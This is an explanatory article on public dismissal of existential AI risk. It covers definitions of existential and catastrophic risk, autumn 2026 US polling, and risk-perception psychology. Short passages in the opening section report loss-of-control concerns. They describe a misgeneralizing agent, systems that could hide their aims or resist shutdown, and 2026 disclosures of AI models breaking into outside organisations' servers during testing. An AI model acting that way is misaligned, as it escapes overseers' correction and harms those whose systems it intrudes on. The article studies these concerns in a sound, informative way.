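# Why warnings of catastrophic AI risk can seem like an elite intellectual game

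## The complaint and the terms needed to judge it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. Several leading AI researchers, and the heads of some companies that build AI, have argued publicly that this possibility deserves serious attention. A common reply is that the worry is abstract, science fiction, or a pastime for clever people with comfortable lives. Whether that reply is fair depends partly on facts about AI and partly on facts about the people who hear the warning. It also depends on what people mean by words such as "risk" and "concern", which both sides use loosely.

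### Existential risk, catastrophic risk and loss of control

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which applied the term to any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. This excludes a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade, which Bostrom classed as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. He added that endurable does not mean acceptable. The definition does include some outcomes that leave people alive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives another reason not to equate existential catastrophe with extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe,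 so the catastrophe must lie in dying out early. US federal law is narrower and defines existential risk as only the potential for human extinction, in Title 6 of the US Code, which PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security* reproduces.

Catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a national or global scale, whether or not humanity survives it. Lawmakers set very different thresholds for it. The same US statute reserves "global catastrophic risk" for events that would significantly harm or set back human civilization. California's 2025 law on large AI developers, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The extinction of eight billion people would harm more than a hundred million times as many people as an event at California's threshold. A person who tells a pollster that AI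 could cause "a catastrophe" may mean either.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The term describes one way a disaster could happen and does not specify how large it would be. A disaster could also happen without loss of control, for example if a terrorist used an obedient system to design a pathogen.

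Loss of control is a concern because developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what a system will learn. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That mistake was harmless, but the fear is that a far more capable system could have a similarly wrong goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so such a system could gain by hiding its aims or resisting shutdown.

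Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for this to happen: the system has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has enough access to do damage. Experts disagree about all three. Some consider extinction plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the capabilities or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour in time.

The evidence about loss of control has been changing. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would permit loss of control. In July, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its AI had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during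 testing. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, so it does not mean "unlikely".

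### How the warning reached the public

The idea that AI could escape human control is about as old as computing. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and less than a decade later the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives. For most of the time since, the subject was discussed mainly in a small academic literature and later on internet forums such as LessWrong, where enthusiasts debated it at length in their own jargon.

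In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, tried to bring the warning about AI catastrophe into ordinary politics with its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority", as it is for other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of bringing the risk further into the "overton window", the range of ideas considered respectable in mainstream debate. The day the statement was published, the headline of The Decoder's *Existential risk* attributed it to the "AI elite".

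In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers whose title states its thesis. Company heads then became more outspoken. In January 2026, the week after he attended the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei published the essay "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, called it a must-read, more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei also harshly criticized some of his allies. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026), he thought that AI "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had often relied on exaggerated language.

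The warnings reached their largest audience so far in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Anthropic's head of alignment science agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the odds of this happening within ten years above 10%. Senators as far apart politically as Chris Murphy and Ted Cruz voiced alarm. Days later Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Compton and Lachter (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* that he and Altman urged world leaders on 23 September to cooperate on governing AI. By then the warning had plainly spread beyond academic circles, but many of the most prominent people giving it still built AI or had done so until very recently.

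### Three complaints in one phrase

The phrase "elite intellectual play" combines three complaints: that the danger is implausible, that it is remote from people's lives, and that talking about it benefits the people who do so. The May 2023 sentence is useful for separating them because each complaint is about a different part of it.

Someone who finds the danger implausible will object to the word "extinction". Pathogens and nuclear weapons have killed enormous numbers of people and AI has not, so to this listener the sentence puts an imaginary danger next to two known ones. The view is common well beyond the general public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* says that people in policy often treat loss of control as speculation, close to science fiction. Only evidence and argument about AI systems can answer this complaint.

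Someone who finds the danger remote will object to the word "priority". She may well accept that AI could end the world, but the rent and her father's care are more pressing to her. Axios describes a typical manager who uses AI as a search engine and drafting aid, worries about his job and does not understand the hype. It also notes that until September the backlash had centred on tangible concerns such as lost jobs, power bills and data centres. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, observed in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19 either. His comparison shows that a danger can be real before anyone feels it, but not what a person with pressing problems should drop to attend to this one.

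The third objection is that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the statement and kept building AI. A warning that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful the product is, and it may invite rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Axios observes that when companies warn of disaster while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". Axios also gives an innocent explanation, which is that the companies work with unreleased models weeks before anyone else sees them, so they are often warning about progress that outsiders cannot observe. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell inside knowledge from salesmanship.

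The complaints are logically independent. Only the charge of implausibility bears directly on whether the danger exists, because a self-interested person can be right and a danger that nobody feels can be real. In practice the complaints reinforce one another, since a listener who distrusts company heads has little reason to accept their evidence. They also call for different answers. A laboratory demonstration of a deceptive AI may sway someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction, but it will not address the concerns of the woman with rent to pay.

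### Concern, likelihood, salience and action

Claims about what the public thinks of AI risk tend to mix up four things. Stated concern is the worry people report when a survey asks about a named danger. Perceived likelihood is how probable they think that danger is. Salience is how high they rank it among the issues they care about. Willingness to act is what they would do about it, from writing to a politician to changing their vote.

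Suppose a pollster asks a bus driver how concerned he is about AI causing human extinction. He answers "very", because extinction would be terrible, though he thinks the chance is one in a thousand. At the next election he will vote on housing and hospital waiting times, and he has never contacted anyone about AI. All of this is consistent. His sister, a translator, considers talk of extinction nonsense but spends her Saturdays on a union campaign against AI at work. She would look unconcerned in a survey about extinction and highly engaged in a survey about political activity on AI.

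*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research mainly from North America and Europe, identifies the ambiguity in the driver's answer. Questions about concern often leave it unclear whether people are reporting how worried they are, given how likely they think the event is, or how worried they would be if it happened. Some 2023 figures in the review show how much this can matter. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, half of about a thousand registered US voters were very or extremely concerned about AI causing extinction. In a poll by the firm Public First, 28% of the US public saw a real risk that AI could cause a breakdown of civilisation within fifty years, the lowest figure for any danger on the list. The two questions differ too much for their percentages to be compared directly, but quoting only the first poll would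 make the country seem more frightened than quoting only the second.

In another study in the review, 400 registered US voters rated the likelihood and impact of various harms from AI. They rated extinction among the most severe. But when Dreksler and colleagues multiplied average likelihood by average impact, nearer harms such as information warfare and cyber attacks stood out. Dreksler and colleagues also found it generally unclear how beliefs about AI risk relate to political behaviour.

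### What polls, focus groups and message tests can show

A poll puts the same questions to a sample of people and estimates what share of the population would give each answer. Its precision depends on the sample size. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people give an answer, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

In a poll of 1,000 respondents who split evenly, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. For 100 low-income respondents within the same poll, it is about 10 points, so many apparent differences between classes may be noise. These figures assume random selection, but Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18% of the AI surveys they could classify used samples in which every member of the population had a known chance of selection.

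Polls on unfamiliar subjects are also less reliable because people answer even when they have no view. Only 11% of the questions in the same database offered "I don't know" as an option. In a 2022 Ipsos poll, 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about a politician the firm had invented.

A focus group is a guided discussion among a handful of people, often six to ten. It can bring out the words people use, the comparisons they draw, and objections that pollsters didn't think to list. It cannot show what percentage of the population holds a view, because recruiters usually choose participants to fit a profile and the moderator rephrases questions as the discussion goes on. Participants also hear one another, so if seven agree with one confident speaker, the group has not given eight independent opinions. Even with eight independent, randomly chosen participants, the formula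 above would give a margin of error of roughly 35 points. The fact that six of eight participants laughed at the idea of AI extinction therefore cannot be generalized beyond that group, though their reasons for laughing may be more useful than a poll.

Message tests compare ways of putting a case. If researchers assign messages to people at random and later answers differ by more than chance would produce, that is good evidence that the messages caused the difference. In a dial test, listeners continuously rate a message while it plays, which can show at which sentence their ratings fell. In maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, people repeatedly choose the most and least compelling item from small sets, and the researchers work out a ranking. The ranking is relative, so a message can come first even if all of them are weak. Participants in message tests also have to attend to messages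 they might ignore in real life, and many tests measure the reaction within minutes. Organisations that pay to test warnings about AI usually have an agenda, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that such organisations may cherry-pick their results.

### Five explanations

Five competing views either explain the dismissal or dispute that it is common. One is that the complaint misjudges the public, because most people tell pollsters that they take the risk seriously. Another is that the danger is too abstract to feel, because it has no identifiable victim or date. A third, which draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, attributes the dismissal to class, because only people free from material pressure can treat distant questions as urgent. Some observers blame the messengers, whom the public distrusts because they build AI, fund it or profit from it. And some critics hold that the dismissal is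 correct, and that a small, socially narrow field has convinced itself of a danger for which it has no good evidence.

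## The view that most people already take the risk seriously

The most direct reply to the complaint is that most of the public already takes the risk seriously, at least in the United States. On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all, which is less than a third of the share who were very concerned.

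### The polls of autumn 2026

Other national polls from the same few weeks had similar results. Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, while industry leaders were issuing their warnings. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called the destruction of humanity by advanced AI "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, including 70% of Kamala Harris's voters in the 2024 presidential election and 60% of Donald Trump's.

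CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This worry is close to the idea of loss of control, which respondents recognised without needing the term. Most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), published on 8 October, reported the latest of these polls, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason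 for opposing a slowdown. However, people rated each goal separately and could call all of them important. Protecting workers scored about as high as keeping AI under control.

People also told pollsters that they would accept slower AI development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. When offered four options for the pace of AI, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. In Politico's poll, which offered a starker choice, 48% preferred a pause and 31% preferred to carry on. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing to a slowdown in a survey, but their answers suggest that the public doesn't see the whole subject as an intellectual game.

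The public does not necessarily fear the same thing as the researchers, though. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it. Both could in principle lead to extinction, so the majority was blaming people rather than rejecting existential risk. Researchers who warn about machines with goals of their own are describing the scenario that a third of Americans find more worrying, and they have to explain to the rest why a machine would try to hurt anyone.

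### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Many Americans were already concerned about human extinction from AI before the warnings of September 2026, so these figures don't on their own show that the warnings persuaded the country. The polling firm YouGov began asking Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In a poll of 20,810 adults that month, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in total. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a total of 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024. YouGov (2026) questioned 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April and found 18% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 45% in total. The one-point difference from 2023 is within the 2026 poll's margin of error of 3.8 points.

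General unease about AI was also no higher in mid-2026 than in 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026. The rise came in the months after ChatGPT's release, well before the public could have read much about AI agents breaking into other companies' servers.

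YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. Sampling error cannot plausibly explain the liberals' rise, since even with only 250 liberals in each poll, the margin of error on the change would be about 9 points, less than half of the 19-point increase. The national figure had not risen by April, so much of the increase may have come over the summer, after the Hugging Face incident, but the two comparisons are too coarse to show when it happened.

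Trump's dismissal of the warnings is one possible reason why conservatives' views did not shift, though nobody has shown that it is the cause. The size of the partisan gap also depends heavily on the question. In Politico's poll, Harris voters and Trump voters were 10 points apart. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", a gap of 24 points between the parties. Many Republicans seem willing to acknowledge a risk but not to describe it in the strongest terms. The warnings were not particularly partisan in 2023, but they could become so.

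### How the question moves the answer

Critics of such polls suspect that the polls themselves prompt the fear, and YouGov checked for this. In its first poll of April 2023, people read about "profound risks to society and humanity" before being asked about extinction. For a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April, YouGov dropped that passage and asked first about human extinction from any cause. It then listed AI alongside eight other possible causes and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, which one in ten did. The share who were concerned was 46% in both polls.

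In the same poll, YouGov ran a small experiment on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. It randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the question. Support was 57% when the question gave no background, 61% when it cited supporters of a pause, and 60% when it cited both supporters and critics. Modest changes in phrasing and order made little difference.

People's answers vary greatly with the kind of judgement they are asked to make. The last two rows of the table below come from a June 2026 poll by the American magazine The Argument, described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

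| Poll | Date and sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; US adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico and Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate; 37% significant or almost certain |
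| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026; 1,099 US adult citizens | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered US voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| The Argument, in Jain | The same voters | Their two most important issues | 6% named AI |

The wording cannot explain the whole drop from 73% to 6%, because the two highest figures date from September, after a summer of incidents and during a month of warnings, while the others date from the spring. But "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end", and someone can sincerely worry about the first while thinking the second improbable. The last two figures come from the same people in the same week, so only the change of question can explain the difference between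 them.

People can be more or less concerned about a catastrophe than their view of its likelihood would suggest. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 62% of people thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Perhaps believers see no point in worrying about something they cannot prevent, or do not regard it as bad. For AI, 44% thought this outcome at least somewhat likely and 46% were concerned, but the people in these two groups were not necessarily the same.

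Naming a danger also raises concern about it. Early in that poll, before any particular cause was mentioned, 43% of people were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing human extinction and 53% about a pandemic doing so. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end humanity is worried about the end of humanity. YouGov attributes the inconsistency to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more convincing than the general claim it falls under. Concern about AI, at 46%, was also slightly higher than concern about extinction in general.

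Alien invasion ranked last of the nine causes on YouGov's list, but a quarter of Americans were still at least somewhat concerned that it would end the human race. One in ten were concerned about all nine causes. Some people will evidently express concern about nearly anything a pollster mentions, so it makes more sense to compare AI's 46% with the 25% for alien invasion than with zero. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

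AI ranks even lower when people have to choose among risks. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Of these, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic, and fewer chose AI. The order may have changed since the events of 2026.

A poll question's conditions also affect what the answers show. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, reported that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. A person who expects proper safeguards can agree without being worried, and "significant harm" includes harms far less severe than extinction. Headlines blur such distinctions. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported the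 Politico result as fear, although people had rated the size of a risk, and 26 of the 63 points came from people who thought it moderate.

### Likely extinction, low priority

The Argument's poll is the most awkward evidence for anyone who thinks that the public is already on board. As well as the 27% who thought extinction from AI likely and the 6% who put AI among their top two issues, it gives the overlap. Exactly a quarter of voters thought AI extinction likely and did not name AI as a top issue. As a share of those who thought extinction likely, this is

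25 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.93,

or about nine in ten. Rounding in the published percentages could move the true figure to anywhere between 89% and 96%.

By the same figures, 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% did so without ranking AI highly, so only about 2% both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue. They make up roughly a third of the 6% who named AI as a top issue. The other two thirds named it without thinking that AI will probably kill everyone. About 7% of the voters who expected extinction named AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of other voters, and with rounded figures this small, the real difference could easily be zero. Believing that AI will probably cause human extinction seems to have had almost no bearing on whether a voter treated AI as a political priority.

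The poll's headline, that a quarter of voters "don't care", reads too much into the question. Voters could choose only two issues, and someone who chose the cost of living and health care may still care about AI a good deal. The question about extinction also gave no date. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 51% of Americans thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, but only 18% within ten. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction centuries from now has little reason to rank it above the cost of living. Others may think the danger is close but doubt that any politician could do anything about it. Some of the 27% were probably giving a quick answer to a strange question and would not defend it for long.

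Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, prefers another explanation, that AI stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares AI with abortion. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* showed that overturning it was unpopular, but not how badly Republicans would suffer once it happened. One result in the poll supports his view. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. YouGov's survey that spring also fits, since 61% of Americans expected AI to affect society a lot but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it might take a crisis to make people care more.

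Other measures from 2026 differ on how important AI had become to the public. In an Ipsos poll that TokenFeed summarised in June, more than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI and development to slow down. But when people said what was on their minds, AI and data centres were not near the top. By contrast, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic pollster David Shor, reported that spring that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. Both findings can be true if those three issues were not near the top either. Blue Rose's voters were also thinking about the economy and inequality, so the result is weak evidence that extinction had become a political issue.

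All of these measurements predate the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July and the warnings of September. The autumn polls found widespread concern, but asking people whether something worries them cannot show which other concerns they consider less important.

### AI in the November midterms

The congressional elections of November 2026 came closer to doing so. Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) described groups tied to the AI and cryptocurrency industries spending millions of dollars on competitive races. Ortutay and Sanders noted a month before the vote that data centres had taken a prominent role in major contests. They interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose first worry about AI was losing his job to "a train of self-driving trucks" on the interstate.

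Candidates seem to have understood their voters the same way. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. It does not list extinction among their issues. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well and the industry's groups badly. This suggests that supporting safety rules did candidates no harm, but it does not show that this support won them seats.

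The elections are an imperfect test of how much people care, because a voter can act on an issue only if the candidates differ on it. In the AP-NORC poll, few Americans thought that either party had an advantage in handling AI, although 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it. A voter in Ohio who feared loss of control might have found that both candidates promised to be tough on data centres, and then voted on petrol prices. Still, politicians in the midterms had a strong incentive to find the issues that move voters, and they mostly chose to talk about AI's effects on household budgets, jobs and children.

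### Outside the United States

The American figures do not necessarily apply to other countries, and differences in wording make direct comparison difficult. In Britain, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), dated 10 September, asked whether this outcome is a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". That question measures whether people find the danger plausible, while YouGov's American series measures how concerned they are.

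Worry about AI also appears to be growing in Britain, as YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported after the September warnings. But in October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that Britons worried especially about privacy and trust, and that half of them used AI every week. Americans have similar priorities. In a YouGov survey from early 2026, 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on personal privacy, compared with 41% who were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

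### How much dismissal is left

Firm dismissal is a minority position in every American poll here that measured it. The share "not at all concerned" was 11% in Quinnipiac's poll and 16% in YouGov's poll of spring 2026. Adding those who were "not so" or "not very" concerned brings the totals to 25% and 38%. YouGov also offered a "not sure" option, which 18% chose. Unconcerned Americans are therefore a minority, but they number in the tens of millions.

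People who are familiar with AI also seem to worry about it. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, concern was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% overall. Age may explain part of this, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned in 2023, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over, and younger people presumably use the tools more. Still, the figures count against the idea that familiarity with AI removes the fear.

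The complaint that catastrophic AI risk is implausible, one of those behind the phrase "elite intellectual play", has much less public support than its confident tone suggests. The complaint that the risk is remote holds up better. Most Americans agree that the danger is worrying when a pollster names it, but hardly any, including those who think extinction likely, choose AI when asked for their own priorities. An advocate trying to convince Americans that AI could be dangerous will mostly be addressing people who already think so, and will still have to give them a reason to act on it despite more immediate concerns such as rent.

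## The view that the danger is too abstract to feel

A voter can believe that AI will probably kill everyone and still name housing and health care as her most important issues. One explanation is that she accepts the danger intellectually but doesn't feel it. Psychologists have argued for about half a century that people judge risks largely by what they can remember, picture and feel, and nobody can remember a human extinction. On this view, the cause is how human minds work, so a surgeon should be as unmoved by the warnings as a cleaner.

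The explanation combines several mechanisms, some much better supported by evidence than others. These mechanisms would also have conflicting effects, and at least one would make people unusually frightened of AI.

### What people can remember and imagine

The oldest of these ideas is the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People who use this mental shortcut judge an event likely if examples come easily to mind. This usually works because common events are easier to recall than rare ones, but vivid stories and news coverage distort the result.

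*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes studies in which American college students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, judged how often 41 causes of death occurred. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, which in fact killed about 15 times as many. They also judged homicide about as common as death by stroke, which was in fact 11 times as common. People's estimates correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths newspapers reported from each cause.

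Experience can also limit the size of disaster that people prepare for. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates observed that people on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the upper bound on the losses they should worry about. He blamed an inability to "conceptualize floods that have never occurred". An AI catastrophe has never occurred either, so people may have the same difficulty imagining one.

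People also overlook causes that nobody has pointed out to them. Slovic and colleagues showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, including a category for all other problems, and asked what share of failures each would cause. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures under "other". Those who saw a version with several major causes missing should have put about 47% there, but their estimates were only double those of the first group. Experienced mechanics did almost as badly. Someone who cannot picture how a computer program would kill anyone may similarly conclude that it couldn't.

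Availability can also make people overestimate a hypothetical danger. In the 1970s, leading researchers in recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, publicly raised the remote possibility that their new organisms could escape and cause contamination. People praised them at first for their sense of responsibility. Then the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and people began to see the scientists as villains. Slovic and colleagues concluded that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. Decades of films about murderous machines should make an AI takeover one of the easier catastrophes to imagine.

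### Psychological distance

According to construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think more abstractly about an event the more distant it seems. The event can be distant in time, in place, in the kind of people it affects, or in how hypothetical it seems. A year before a friend's wedding, a guest may think about love and celebration, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. If extinction by AI seems far off and hypothetical, the theory predicts that people will think of it in general terms that don't suggest any action.

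In Liberman and Trope's 1998 experiment on distance in time, people who imagined activities in the distant future described them more in terms of purposes and less in terms of concrete steps, a very large effect of 0.92 standard deviations. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated the experiment with 2,941 people and found an effect of 0.08. They also repeated a study of distance in place, where the effect fell from 0.55 to 0.04, and ran new tests of hypothetical and social distance. Hypothetical distance had an effect of 0.03. Social distance initially seemed to make people think less abstractly, but this effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for how positive the answer options sounded. In all, 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions took part.

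Defenders of the theory object in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many of the replication's participants were inattentive or not native speakers, that some translations changed the meaning of the materials, and that some manipulations were weak or confusing. They also report a reanalysis and a new study that show an effect of distance in time. The effect may exist, but if detecting it takes attentive participants and carefully chosen materials, it is unlikely to be the reason millions of people ignore a warning in the news.

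Campaigners usually care more about action than about abstract thinking, and the effect of distance on action has been tested most thoroughly on climate change. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed the evidence and found little support for the idea that distance is a major barrier to action. According to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), the review's 27 opinion polls showed that most people saw climate change as happening now and nearby. Even in 1997, almost half of Americans thought it had already begun.

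People who saw climate change as more distant were not consistently less willing to act. Reynolds (2024), in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?*, describes the reverse case, in which people who expected serious consequences for society but few for themselves strongly supported climate policies. Experiments that tried to make climate change feel closer also had little effect on action. For example, people who watched videos about local damage did not differ in their intentions from those who watched videos about damage far away.

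The climate findings apply only partly to AI. Extreme weather has already affected many people, whereas AI has not come close to wiping out humanity, so the danger from AI may feel more distant. YouGov's finding that far more Americans expect AI to affect society a lot than expect it to affect their own lives suggests that it does. The climate experiments may also have failed because most participants already felt close to the problem, leaving little distance to remove. Still, researchers have tested the idea that people will act once a danger feels near most heavily on climate change, and found little support for it there, so advocates who rely on it for AI need separate evidence.

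### Dread and unfamiliarity

Paul Slovic tried to explain why some dangers frighten people far more than their death tolls would suggest. His team asked experts and several groups of lay people to rate thirty technologies and activities on nine traits, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily. Nuclear power scored at or near the undesirable end of every scale. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) made this approach widely known. He grouped the traits into two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, which researchers still commonly use.

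Sacramento State's *Honors 101*, course notes that draw on Slovic's work, lists the traits that make a risk dreaded or unfamiliar. People dread risks that are involuntary, uncontrollable, fatal, catastrophic, unfair, increasing, hard to reduce and dangerous to future generations. A risk is unfamiliar if it is new, delayed and impossible to observe, and if neither scientists nor the people exposed to it understand it.

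Extinction by AI fits almost every item on both lists. The only doubtful one is unfairness, because everyone would die, but it may still apply because a few people would have made most of the money beforehand. Slovic's scheme therefore predicts that people will be very afraid of AI, and the widespread concern in the autumn polls is at least consistent with that. Anyone who says psychology makes people indifferent to AI risk has to explain why the same psychology made them so afraid of nuclear power.

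Part of the answer may be that "AI" brings different things to mind. A chatbot that helps someone write a letter to her landlord is familiar, voluntary and apparently harmless, almost the opposite of a nuclear reactor. The warning will sound absurd to her if she pictures that chatbot, but not if she pictures an autonomous weapon. Slovic's dimensions also describe how risky people consider a danger once someone has named it, not whether they will think of it when choosing how to vote.

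### Eight billion deaths

People's feelings about a disaster do not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so the size of an extinction may not make up for its lack of vividness. Each additional death adds less to the emotional response, an effect psychologists call psychophysical numbing. A disaster with 20,000 victims, for example, does not feel twice as bad as one with 10,000.

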